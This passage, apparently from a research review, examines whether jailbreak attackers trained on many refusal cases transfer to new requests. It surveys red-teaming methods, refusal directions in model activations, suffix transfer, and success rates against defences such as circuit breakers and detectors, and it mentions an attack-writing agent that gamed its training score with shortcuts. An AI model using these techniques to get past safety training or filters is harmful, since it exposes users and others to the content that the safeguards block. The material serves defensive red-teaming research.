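Du and colleagues mainly tested whether a prior carries over from one classifier to another, but an attacker trained on many refusal cases needs it to carry over from one request to another. Their attacker also saw numerical scores showing whether each change had helped, while a refusal often gives little indication of how close the attack came.

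### Unfamiliar problems

A prior can help only if problems have something in common. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, makes this precise. If every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of answers gets equal weight, then all search methods that never repeat an answer, including blind guessing, perform equally well on average.

For example, suppose an attacker has three rewritings, each of which either works or fails, and the eight possible targets are equally likely. If the first two rewritings fail, two possible targets remain. The third rewriting works on one and fails on the other, so its chance of working is still one half, regardless of the first two results.

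The theorem depends on weighting all possible problems equally. Under that assumption, nearly all problems have no pattern to learn, whereas real problems often do. A prior can therefore still be useful, but any gain on one group of problems comes with a loss on the rest. Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude that specialization is the only way to improve on generic methods. Among refusal cases, target A comes closest to the theorem's assumption, because knowing which rewriting works on one case doesn't help predict what will work on the next.

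The optimizer that Andrychowicz and colleagues trained on a small network shows the risk of specialization. It still worked when they doubled the number of units or added a layer, but it stopped working properly when they changed the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input. Someone choosing test problems in advance might well have expected the extra layer to cause more trouble than the new activation function.

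VeLO's results show how much the choice of test problems can matter. *VeLO* (2022) reports that it was on average more than seven times faster than Adam, a standard optimizer, even when Adam's step size was tuned, and that it did badly on only a handful of problems. Rezk and colleagues then compared it with five standard optimizers with default settings on four tasks from an MLCommons benchmark. VeLO had the lowest training error on one task, but on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its error was more than twice Adam's. They suggest that the original tests were too similar to VeLO's training tasks and included too few competitors.

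*Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) cites experiments in which several learned methods for controlling or choosing optimizers also failed on test problems unlike their training problems, while classical algorithms still worked.

More recent learned optimizers have done much better on unfamiliar tasks. Moudgil and colleagues trained one for 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with images of only 8 by 8 pixels. It then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than anything in its training, and was competitive with a well-tuned standard optimizer. VeLO had failed on models with more than 600 million parameters. The new optimizer learned less than VeLO did, since it chooses only the direction of each step and the user still has to tune the step size. A prior that leaves some choices to the user may therefore carry over to more problems.

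Better training can help as well. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) attributes many earlier failures to training runs that were too short. Longer runs substantially improved results on unfamiliar tasks, and training still took less than 7 GPU-hours. If one learned solver fails, that is therefore only weak evidence that a better one would fail too.

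The damage from a bad prior also depends on how easy it is to detect a bad answer. Amos suggests that when answers are quick to check, the user can flag the shared solver's failures and solve those problems again with conventional methods. Attacks on refusals have such a check because a judge scores every response.

In the earlier example, the attacker would use 20 queries on a trained attempt and add a 500-query fresh search only if that attempt failed. If the trained attempt succeeded in 60% of cases, the attacker would use an average of 20 + 0.4 × 500 = 220 queries per case, and the queries saved would make up for those used in training after 215 cases. Excluding training, this approach uses fewer queries on average than fresh search alone if the trained attempt succeeds in more than 4% of cases. If it never succeeded, the attacker would use 520 queries per case instead of 500 and still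 find everything the fresh search finds. These figures assume an accurate judge, since labeling a harmless response a success would end the attack too early.

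## What an attacker can carry from one refusal to the next

A per-prompt test discards whatever the attacker learned from one case before moving on to the next. If an attacker keeps some of that information, the form it is stored in limits how useful it can be on a new request. Some forms are meta-learning in the strict sense, where training improves the work the attacker still does on each new request, while others only amortize that work.

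| What the attacker keeps | What it does with a new request | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed text | Adds the same words as before | Reuse, the simplest form of amortization |
| A distribution over texts, stored in a model's weights | Writes an attack without waiting for the target's reply | Amortized |
| A way of adapting to feedback | Tries an attack, reads the reply and adjusts | Strict meta-learning, if training rewarded the result after adjustment |
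| A program for attacking or searching | Runs the program on the request | Strict meta-learning, if the program searches and its developer chose it for its search results on other cases |

### Fixed texts and trained models

A universal jailbreak is the most ambitious kind of fixed text. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, set out how finding one differs from a fresh search and from training an attacker. Let *L*(*x*, *q*) be the loss when the attacker adds text *q* to request *x*. The loss is low when the target is likely to comply and the added text reads naturally. Over the same set of requests:

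- a fresh search looks for the best *q* for each *x* separately;
- a universal attack looks for the single *q* with the lowest total loss, Σ*L*(*xᵢ*, *q*);
- a trained attacker has weights θ that minimize Σ*L*(*xᵢ*, *q*_θ(*xᵢ*)), where *q*_θ(*x*) is the text the model writes after reading *x*.

The best possible trained model does at least as well as the best universal text, because it could ignore the request and write that text every time. A perfect search on each request does at least as well as either.

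Paulus and colleagues, including Amos, trained a language model on the third problem by alternating two steps. They searched for additions to the request that scored better than the model's own, then fine-tuned the model to write them. The trained model takes one or two seconds per request, excluding training, while the searches it replaces take from 20 minutes to several hours. The team calls the method amortized optimization. The name fits because the model reads the request but does not revise its text in response to the target's reply.

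Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, also trained a language model to write attacks in one pass, but theirs writes both the harmful request and its wording instead of starting from a given request. Training aims to make the probability of each prompt proportional to a reward, which combines how toxic a classifier finds the target's response with how natural the prompt reads. This objective spreads the attacks over many prompts, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few high-scoring ones. Lee and colleagues call this amortized inference, because the model learns the distribution in advance and can then sample from it with little computation. Such an attacker can reveal what kinds of failure a target has, but it cannot by itself produce an attack success rate for a fixed list of refusal cases, because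 it chooses its own requests.

### Attackers that adapt

An attacker that reads the target's replies can carry a way of responding to them from one refusal to the next. *Metis* (2026) treats jailbreaking as learning a policy for diagnosing failed attempts and changing strategy during the conversation. This is meta-learning in the strict sense if the attacker learns the policy on some requests and uses it on others.

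*Red-Bandit* (2025) is harder to classify because it combines amortized attackers with adaptation during the attack. It trains several expert attackers, then picks among them with a bandit algorithm, a standard method that gradually shifts towards the options that have worked. The experts are amortized because their training reward scores individual prompts. The bandit algorithm adapts without needing to have seen other refusal cases.

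### Programs that attack or search

In 2026 several teams used AI agents to write the attack program itself. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) gave a coding agent a program that generates jailbreak prompts. In each round the agent edits the program, runs it for five minutes and keeps the edit only if the score improves. Attack success makes up 60% of the score, and the rest rewards variety, novelty and coverage of harm categories and targets. The agent also keeps notes from one round to the next.

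Gautam and colleagues tested how much the agent's freedom matters by running 30 rounds against GPT-4.1 under three sets of rules.

| What the agent could change | Mean attack success, rounds 18–30 | Best round |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings | 46% | 55% |
| Settings and the list of techniques | 64% | 83% |
| The whole program | 79% | 85% |

The agent that could only add techniques nearly matched the unrestricted one in its best round but did not keep up that rate. The comparison covers only one target. The agent also kept notes in all three versions, so the results do not show what the notes contributed.

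AutoRISE generates its own requests within eight harm categories, and the team turned its output into two benchmarks of 200 prompts each. Running the benchmarks sends a model these fixed prompts without running the program that wrote them, which cost $116 in API fees to develop. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to strict meta-learning. Its agent designs attack procedures that accept any request, query the target and use the judge's feedback. In each generation the agent proposes several designs, and the one with the highest attack success rate survives. Selection therefore favors procedures that do well after working on a request.

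*Claudini* (2026) applies the same idea to search algorithms that use a model's gradients to find short strings of text. The agent starts with more than 30 published algorithms and rewrites them to search better with a fixed amount of computation. In one experiment, the target was an OpenAI safety filter that labels messages safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others, all concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best algorithms from two runs got 75% and 80% of the requests past the filter, compared with 48% for the best existing algorithm.

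In a second experiment, the agent developed algorithms for making three small models output random strings of ten tokens (words or fragments of words), without ever seeing a harmful request. The best algorithm then succeeded in 100% of 50 prompt injection tests on a model hardened against such attacks, compared with 82% for the best existing algorithm after tuning. Since the training involved no refusals, the improvement must come from better searching. The result supports premise 1, that learning across tasks can beat a fresh search, but does not test premise 2, that refusals share weaknesses.

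Carrying over the algorithm also worked better than carrying over its output. Late in one run, the agent began taking shortcuts, such as starting each search from the best string found in the previous search. Its training scores improved dramatically, but its results on held-out cases did not.

### Borderline cases

A human expert with years of practice fits the strict definition well, because the expert has learned from many targets and requests and still works on each new request by trial and error. But nobody can list the expert's training cases, so a tester cannot tell which refusal cases are held out. *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (2025), which presents an automated attacker modelled on human red-teamers, separates choosing a tactic from carrying it out. Even the best tactic fails if carried out badly, so a written list of an expert's tactics would preserve only part of what the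 expert knows.

A tester who runs a public library of known jailbreaks in the same order on every case starts with the results of other people's searches, because people added those jailbreaks after they had worked on other requests. This is a form of amortization, with the work of searching spread over a community. Although the tester learns nothing from one case to the next, the test is not fully per-prompt, because its starting state reflects other refusal cases.

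The library becomes part of a learning attacker once the tester uses earlier results to decide what to try next. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared an attacker that combined harmful requests and tactics at random with one that learned from results which combinations to favour. Both drew on the same crowdsourced collection. The learning attacker did substantially better on measures of both effectiveness and diversity, so some of what it learned from earlier combinations must have applied to later ones.

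Two equally skilled testers, only one of whom keeps a notebook, can illustrate the third case. Both get the same number of attempts per test case, and they have the same chance of success on the first one. After that, the tester with the notebook can start from their notes, even though neither tester's budget has changed and nobody has trained a model. That tester is no longer running a per-prompt test, and their score may depend on the order of the test cases.

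The notebook would help greatly on target B, where one rewriting works on every case, but would be useless on target A, where each case needs a different one. Running the same attacker on the same cases with and without memory therefore directly measures how far the cases share weaknesses that this attacker can use. A small difference would be weaker evidence than a large one, because the attacker might have kept poor notes.

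### The refusal direction

Work on the inside of language models suggests one reason why refusals might share weaknesses. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Such a list can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues compared the activations for harmful and harmless requests. They defined the refusal direction as the difference between the two averages:

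*v* = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests.

*Minionese* (2026) summarizes the finding that removing this component from the activations suppresses refusals of harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. If all refusals depend on one component, anything that weakens it could help an attacker with every request.

Later work found more than one such component. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched directly for directions that control refusal instead of taking a difference of averages. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that control refusal separately and in combination. Some combinations in the larger sets worked poorly, so the number of useful dimensions is probably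 small.

Perpendicular directions can still influence each other as activations pass through the layers, so Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for directions where removing one leaves the strength of the others unchanged at every layer. They found several. On a small Gemma model, removing more of them at once made more attacks succeed, and removing four or more worked better than removing the original refusal direction. Text alone could also weaken one of these directions, and strings that did this jailbroke the model 36% of the time.

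These results complicate the shared structure but do not remove it. The researchers found each direction by training on many harmful requests at once, so each is a weakness that many requests share. An attacker has more to learn about a model with five such directions, and a developer who fixes one may leave the others.

### Transfer from one request to another

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) measured how often an attack made for one request works on another. They took 100 harmful requests and four open-weight models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. For each request and model, they used a standard search to produce 100 suffixes, which are nonsense strings added to the end of the request. They then tried each of a model's 10,000 suffixes on the 99 requests it was not made for, giving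 990,000 pairs per model. Their automated judge agreed with human raters 98.65% of the time.

For each pair they measured how far the suffix moved the activations away from the refusal direction. If *a*(*x*) is the activation for request *x* and *a*(*x*, *s*) the activation with suffix *s* added, this push is

push = *a*(*x*) · *v* − *a*(*x*, *s*) · *v*,

where the dot multiplies matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. Separately, they used an independent language model to measure how similar in meaning the new request was to the one behind the suffix. The table shows how much the odds of success rise when each measure increases by one standard deviation, calculated from their regression coefficients.

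| Target | Stronger push | Closer meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | × 35 | × 1.21 |
| Vicuna 13B | × 18 | × 1.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | × 13 | × 1.25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | × 3.6 | × 1.17 |

When Ball and colleagues measured similarity with the target's own activations, the effect was somewhat larger, but similarity still explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Differences between suffixes and between requests mattered far more. Some suffixes worked on many requests, some requests succeeded with many suffixes, and a few suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. An attacker might therefore learn as much from an unrelated request as from one on the same topic.

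The link between push and success is less surprising than it looks, because Ball and colleagues measured the push on the same request they were attacking. A large push may therefore partly describe a successful attack rather than predict one. They also ran a test on Llama 3.2 with 20 requests, in which 552 of 40,000 pairs succeeded (about 1.4%). When they made the search favour a stronger push, the number rose to 855, which suggests that the push helps to cause success.

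Even then, about 98% of the pairs failed. That model does have shared weaknesses, but a suffix picked at random will rarely exploit them. The average is a poor guide to what a selective attacker could do, because such an attacker would keep only the few suffixes that work widely.

These four models are small and old, but AutoRISE offers some evidence from stronger ones. In a run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, 97% of the successful attacks were of two kinds that the agent devised during the run. One would expect this if many requests shared a few weaknesses, but the attack program also wrote the requests, so it may have favoured those that suited its attacks.

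### Evidence against a single shared weakness

An attack shared across inputs can be much weaker than one made for each input. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, tested a detector of AI-generated images by changing a narrow band at the edge of each image. Without an attack, the detector mistook 5.5% of the generated images for real ones. A single change applied to every image raised that to 34.5%, while a change optimized for each image raised it to 78%. The shared change produced about 40% of the increase that the individually optimized changes did.

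Image detection is only an analogy for refusal, and the shared change in that experiment corresponds to a fixed text. A trained model that adapts its attack to each input could close some of the gap. Still, the result shows that a real shared weakness can account for less than half of what an attacker could find by searching separately for each input.

Different kinds of refusal also differ inside the model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate refusal directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crime, professional advice and requests beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions were only moderately similar, and a few were almost perpendicular. They then removed each direction in turn and counted how many harmful requests the model stopped refusing. For comparison, they did the same with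 a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one category (range) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
| From all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

An attacker trained on one type of request may do poorly on others, while one trained on a broad mixture may do well. Similarly, Du and colleagues' meta attack on image classifiers needed training on several classifiers. But the mixture in this experiment included every category in the test, so the result does not show that a broadly trained attacker would succeed on a new category.

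Joad and colleagues also report that removing the general safety direction suppressed refusals in other safety categories, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures for single categories. It is therefore unsettled how far a weakness in these models carries from one safety topic to another. Adding a direction usually made the models refuse nearly everything, whichever category the direction came from. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen refusing only about half of the prompts and Llama about two thirds. Otherwise, the directions differed mainly in how they made the models refuse, for example with a moral judgment or a statement that the model has no body. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) extends that finding to requests for a model's hidden instructions, which a Gemma model could still refuse in the language it uses for harmful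 content.

Deployed systems can also have different safeguards for different domains. A developer might add a separate filter for requests about biological weapons but rely on the model's own refusals for fraud. An attacker that practised on fraud would have learned nothing about the filter. The evidence for premise 2 is therefore strongest for requests that face the same safeguards on the same model. Most of that evidence comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

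### What a defence would have to change

Rearranging the model's internals would not be enough. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two simple networks that give the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently. Any change to the input must affect both outputs equally, but a change designed for one network's activations usually has little effect when applied to the other's. If one representation is a random rotation of the other in 4,096 dimensions, the paper's formula implies that such a change keeps only about 1% of its effect on average. A defence that moved the refusal direction without changing the model's answers could therefore stop someone tampering with the activations, but would do nothing against an attack written in words.

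To remove the shared structure, a developer would have to change how the system responds, so that a wording that works on one request is no longer more likely to work on others. One approach is to combine safeguards that fail for different reasons. If a wording gets past each of two checks 10% of the time and their failures are independent, it gets past both 1% of the time. If both checks have the same weakness, it still gets past both 10% of the time.

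A second check might use the model's internal representations. *Minionese* describes research from 2025 that found separate directions for recognizing harm and for refusing. Under some jailbreaks, a model stopped refusing but still represented the request as harmful. A safeguard that read the harm direction could catch those attacks. Joad and colleagues also cite training methods that disrupt the model's internal representation of harmful content, which might stop an answer even after an attack has suppressed the refusal. Either method could introduce a new weakness if one kind of wording defeats it on every request.

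Developers cannot train a model on every harmful request, so they need refusals to generalize from the examples they have. That probably requires a shared mechanism for recognizing harm, and a flaw in that mechanism can cause failures in several domains. Separate safeguards for each domain avoid some of these shared failures, but they only protect against the requests they cover.

A per-prompt test might show no improvement when a developer removes shared structure. Turning target B into target A, for example, would remove the advantage of an attacker with memory but would not change the score of an attacker that starts over on every case.

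## How trained attackers do on requests they have not seen

Practice on other requests does not help an attacker with a new request on target A, but it gives the attacker almost everything it needs on target B. Results on held-out cases, which the attacker did not see in training, show where real targets fall between these extremes. These cases can also test premise 3, that trained attackers expose failures that per-prompt tests miss, if per-prompt attackers have tried them too.

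### An attacker trained on 60 requests

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. Its method, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization, trains a diffusion language model as the attacker. This type of model fills in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Given a harmful request, the attacker fills in 32 tokens to produce a prompt for the target. In each of six training cycles, the attacker writes 15,360 prompts, the target responds, and a judge scores every response for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The attacker then learns to favour the prompts that scored highest for each request over those that scored lowest. The method needs only the target's written responses, so it also works on models that developers offer only as an online service.

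Limbach and colleagues used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark with ten categories. They randomly assigned six requests from each category to training and four to testing. For each target, they trained one attacker on the 60 training requests and froze its weights. The attacker then wrote 512 prompts for each held-out request without using the target's replies, so it is an amortized attacker and not a meta-learner in the strict sense.

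Most of the attackers in the comparison also got 512 responses per request. The fresh searches were GCG, which uses the target's gradients to find a string of tokens to add to the request; best-of-N, which randomly changes the request's spelling and capitals; and PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request and revises it based on the target's reply. PAIR ran in two versions, one with 90 responses over three rounds and one with 512 responses in a single round. The team also tested the diffusion model as it was before training, along with AmpleGCG and Jailbreak-R1, which other researchers had trained earlier. An attacker succeeded on a request if the judge scored at least one response above 0.8.

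The table shows the percentage of the 40 held-out requests on which each attacker succeeded.

| Target | Best fresh search | Untrained attacker | AmpleGCG | Jailbreak-R1 | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 80 | 53 | 7 | 78 | 90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85 | 68 | 25 | 88 | 97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, detector | 23 | 30 | 0 | 55 | 65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 50 | 0 | 68 | 80 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 12 | 25 | 0 | 17 | 72 |
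| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers and detector | 7 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 57 |
| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 12 | 23 | 0 | 38 | 45 |
| Llama, continuous adversarial training | 17 | 23 | 0 | 45 | 53 |

Circuit breakers are a form of training that diverts a model's internal activations when the model handles harmful content. The detector is a separate model that inspects prompts and responses and replaces harmful output with a refusal.

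On the target with circuit breakers, the trained attacker succeeded on 29 of the 40 requests. GCG, the two versions of PAIR and best-of-N succeeded on 0, 2, 5 and 5. Together they broke at most 12 requests, so the trained attacker broke at least 17 on which every fresh search failed. The untrained attacker succeeded on 10 requests, so it also failed on at least seven of those 17. If the judge is right about the responses to these requests, they are the kind of failure that premise 3 requires.

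The advantage was much smaller on targets without added defences. On the plain Llama 3 8B, the trained attacker broke 32 requests and best-of-N broke 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the training requests, the two tied at 73%. Random misspellings alone broke most requests on that target, so a learned prior could add little.

The comparison probably also understates what a fresh search can do. The version of PAIR with 512 responses used them all in a single round, so it could not revise its attempts, and the version that could revise had only 90. No search that used only written replies had both all 512 responses and the chance to learn from its failures on a request. As with the attacks on image classifiers, a better search might have closed part of the gap.

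The held-out requests were slightly easier than the training ones. On average across the targets in the table, the fresh searches did two to four percentage points better on the held-out requests, and the trained attacker's success rate rose from 64% to 70%. The untrained attacker scored about 36% on both sets. The trained attacker's result suggests that it had not simply memorized prompts for its training requests, but its higher score isn't evidence that it is better at attacking new requests, since the held-out ones were easier.

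The 512 responses per request do not include those the attacker received from each target during training. Six cycles of 15,360 prompts added 92,160 responses. Spread over the 40 held-out requests, that is another 2,304 responses each, which the fresh searches did not get. After training, the attacker reached a 30% success rate with 11 attempts per request in the team's efficiency comparison, while the untrained attacker needed 252. By the break-even rule, that saving would offset the training queries after about 380 requests.

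### How many of the successes were real

The same judge scored these results and provided the training signal, so the attacker may have learned what this judge scores highly as well as how to break the target. Limbach and colleagues checked for this in two ways.

One of the team labelled up to 100 responses for each combination of attacker and target, all of which the judge had scored above 0.8, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. The share that were truly harmful, *p*, is the judge's precision. If a request has *k* responses that the judge counted as successes, the chance that at least one is real is

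1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*,

and the corrected attack success rate is the average of this value over all requests. A request with no such responses counts as zero.

The judge overstated success most, by 213%, for the untrained baseline attacker on the target with circuit breakers. It had counted only 65 responses as successes, so the annotator could read all of them. The judge's success rate was 36.7% and the annotator's was 11.7%, consistent with 22 and 7 of the 60 training requests. The trained attacker's success rate also fell after correction, most of all on this target, but it was still clearly higher than the untrained attacker's.

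The correction is weakest where an attacker has many apparent successes on the same request. With a precision of 30%, one apparent success counts as 0.3 of a broken request, but ten count as 0.97, because the formula treats them as ten independent chances. If the judge makes the same mistake about all ten, the true figure could be zero. A trained attacker that repeats one style of prompt is especially likely to cause repeated mistakes. Limbach and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be correlated and that precision may vary between requests. They also point out two biases in the other direction, which are that uncertainty about *p* lowers the corrected rate on average and that the formula ignores harmful responses that scored below 0.8.

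The second check used the HarmBench classifier, a judge that played no part in training. On the held-out requests, it gave these success rates:

| Target | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 50% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 33% | 53% |
| Llama, continuous adversarial training | 28% | 53% |

The experiment's most striking result, the 47-point lead on the target with circuit breakers, is among the most sensitive to the choice of judge. Under the new judge, it shrinks to 10 points, or four requests out of 40. The leads on the two adversarially trained targets hold up much better, at 20 and 25 points. The new judge doubled the untrained attacker's score on circuit breakers, although the human check suggests that the original judge had already counted too many of that attacker's successes. The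 smaller gap may therefore be due more to the new judge's leniency than to any weakness in the trained attacker.

Success rates also depend on the cut-off. When the team lowered it from 0.8 to 0.5, the trained attacker succeeded on all 40 requests against this target, and the untrained one succeeded on 85%. Against the plain Llama 3 8B, even best-of-N succeeded on all 40.

### Less familiar requests

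Every category in the Munich test also appeared in training, so the experiment shows transfer to new requests of familiar kinds. Two other teams tested attackers on requests less like those in training, and both used a different judge for the test.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (*Learning to Attack and Defend*, 2026) trained attackers by reinforcement learning on part of AdvBench, with GPT-4.1 as both the target and the training judge. They tested the attackers on the held-out quarter of AdvBench and on the standard requests in HarmBench, a separate collection, with the HarmBench classifier as judge. The table compares each attacker with the same model before training, given the same instructions.

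| Attacker | AdvBench, untrained | AdvBench, trained | HarmBench, untrained | HarmBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, one message | 15.8% | 72.5% | 29.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, up to five turns | 27.5% | 90.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, one message | 23.3% | 79.1% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, up to five turns | 59.1% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, one message | 0% | 79.1% | 0.5% | 71.0% |

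The trained attackers did about as well on the separate collection as on the set-aside quarter of AdvBench, so what they learned was not specific to AdvBench. But a larger budget also helped. On HarmBench, the untrained 14B model gained 27 points when it was allowed up to five turns instead of one message, more than half of what training added to its one-message score. The table does not include a fresh search with the same budget, so it shows that training improves an attacker but not that a per-prompt test would have missed the same failures.

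Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that their attackers settled on a narrow set of framings during training. Two techniques for keeping the attackers' output varied did not solve the problem. If a few framings work on most HarmBench requests, the target must have weaknesses that many requests share, as premise 2 requires. But a narrow attacker will miss failures that need a different approach, so we can infer little from its score about the target's other weaknesses.

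In a more demanding test at NVIDIA, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to pursue goals it had never met from descriptions in plain language. Their paper, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, took goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding vulnerabilities in language models. They kept a separate set of goals out of training, choosing ones that ordinary content-safety data covers poorly or not at all, so not all of them are refusal cases in the usual sense. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, trained on about 36,000 prompts, each asking it to write an attack for a given goal. A language model judged the results using a scoring guide written by another model.

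On the training goals, the average attack success rate rose from 33.9% before training to 85%. On the unseen goals, it rose from 20.9% to 37.8%, in a test that used 29,400 prompts and scored the responses with garak's own detectors. These detectors were not used in training and mostly look for fixed patterns in the text, so an attacker that had only learned to exploit its training judge would have been unlikely to improve its score under them.

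The 37.8% is the higher of two results and came from the best attacker trained against one particular target. The attacker that scored best in validation, on the training goals, reached 29.4% on the unseen goals. A tester who had to choose an attacker in advance by its validation score would have got the lower figure, an improvement of about 8 points instead of 17.

The detectors add some noise because they can miss a harmful response that takes an unexpected form or count an unusual refusal as a success. On some unseen goals, both the trained and the untrained attacker scored zero because the step that turned goals into prompts had changed the goal, so the attacker was pursuing a different goal from the one the detector checked for. Padmakumar and colleagues also saw success on some unseen goals peak early while performance on the training goals was still improving, which suggests that the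 attacker was overfitting after its first pass through the training data.

Trained attackers have also generalized to new tasks in tests on AI agents. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained an attacker to talk a tool-using model into prohibited actions. It succeeded on 67.0% of very difficult held-out tasks, compared with 1.7% for the baseline.

### When training did not carry over

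In the Munich experiment, AmpleGCG did worse than the best fresh search on every target. It had been trained to produce the kind of string that GCG searches for, but it succeeded on only 25% of held-out requests on Qwen 2.5 7B and none on the plain Llama 3 8B, while GCG succeeded on 82% and 60%. Jailbreak-R1 was also trained elsewhere and then frozen, but it beat the best fresh search on six of the eight targets. A frozen attacker can therefore work on a new target, but training it on many requests does not guarantee that it will.

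Limbach and colleagues tried each of their attackers on the other targets. Attacks carried over well between targets of similar robustness and poorly between targets of very different robustness. Attackers trained on a weakly defended model had not learned how to attack a hardened one, while those trained on a hardened model did worse on weak ones, apparently because they were still working around defences that were not there.

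The team's test on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind a content filter, is a partial exception. With 128 attempts per request, an attacker trained on Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded on 92.5% of requests, compared with 85.0% for one trained on GLM-5.3-Flash itself, 27.5% for the untrained attacker and 22.5% for Jailbreak-R1. Limbach and colleagues suspect that the less robust Qwen model gave its attacker more early successes to learn from. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme lack of early successes in prompt injection. Training directly against two GPT-5.6 models gave a 0% success rate, while an attacker trained on progressively stronger targets, starting with weaker models, carried over to tasks and targets it had not seen.

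Training can even make an attacker weaker. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared two attackers, each trained alongside a defending model that was learning to resist it. It tested both attackers with 600 harmful requests on four targets that were new to both. The requests came from the same collection as the training requests, so the test mainly measured transfer to new targets.

| Attacker | Average success on four unseen targets |
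|---|---|
| Untrained model | 33.5% |
| Earlier method (MAGIC), 150 steps | 43.9% |
| Earlier method (MAGIC), 300 steps | 14.3% |
| New method (DACE), 150 steps | 63.5% |
| New method (DACE), 300 steps | 67.7% |

After 300 training steps, the attacker from the earlier method found fewer failures than the untrained model on all four targets. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having narrowed to a few rewritings that earned high rewards during training. Their own method also rewards the attacker for using combinations of topic and style that it has neglected, and its attacker kept improving.

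Training on more requests does not necessarily help either. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) found early on that training an attacker on 100 harmful behaviours was less efficient and gave poorer results than training on a smaller set, so the attacker was trained on 15 and tested on the other 85. The attacker took a separate learning step for each behaviour, so a longer list may have left too little practice on each. This result does not show that variety is harmful in general, since the Munich attacker trained successfully on 60 requests with far more attempts.

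Unlike the Munich attacker, this one reads the target's replies and revises its prompt over five rounds. Its training reward was its best score from any round, so it learned to do well after adjusting, which makes it a meta-learner in the strict sense. It had eight sessions of five rounds, or 40 attempts, on each behaviour. The table compares its success rate with that of a fixed set of existing jailbreaks against models with one of the study's two defences. This defence trains a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one.

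| Defended target | Fixed jailbreaks | Trained attacker, 15 seen behaviours | Trained attacker, 85 unseen behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 51% | 60% | 31% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18% | 20% | 31% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14% | 53% | 58% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0% | 67% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0% | 0% | 1% |

On Gemma, the attacker did as well on unseen behaviours as on the training behaviours, and far better than the fixed jailbreaks. On Phi-4-reasoning, it broke 10 of the 15 training behaviours but only about 5 of the 85 new ones, so most of what it had learned did not transfer. That was still more than the fixed jailbreaks, which broke none. On the smaller Qwen model, the trained attacker did worse on unseen behaviours than the fixed jailbreaks did, even with 40 attempts.

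The figures for seen behaviours are rough because they come from only 15 training behaviours. The 95% confidence interval for the 67% figure runs from 42% to 85%. Shah and colleagues also used the same judge in training and testing. They did not run the attacker without training, so the table does not show how much of the effect comes from training and how much from having 40 attempts with feedback.

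### Extra feedback or shared learning

A trained attacker usually differs from a fresh search in several ways. It may use a different model to write its prompts, it has received far more feedback from a target, and it has pooled that feedback across many requests. Premise 1 is only about the pooling, but a comparison that changes all three cannot show which one produced the gain.

Testing the same model before and after training removes most of the first difference. A little of it remains in the Munich experiment because the untrained version ran with its original settings, which produced longer prompts than the trained attacker's. The team's tuning runs suggest that prompt length mattered little.

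The trained attacker had received no feedback on the held-out requests before the test, so whatever helped it must have carried over from other requests. But what carried over was not necessarily knowledge of weaknesses that refusals share.

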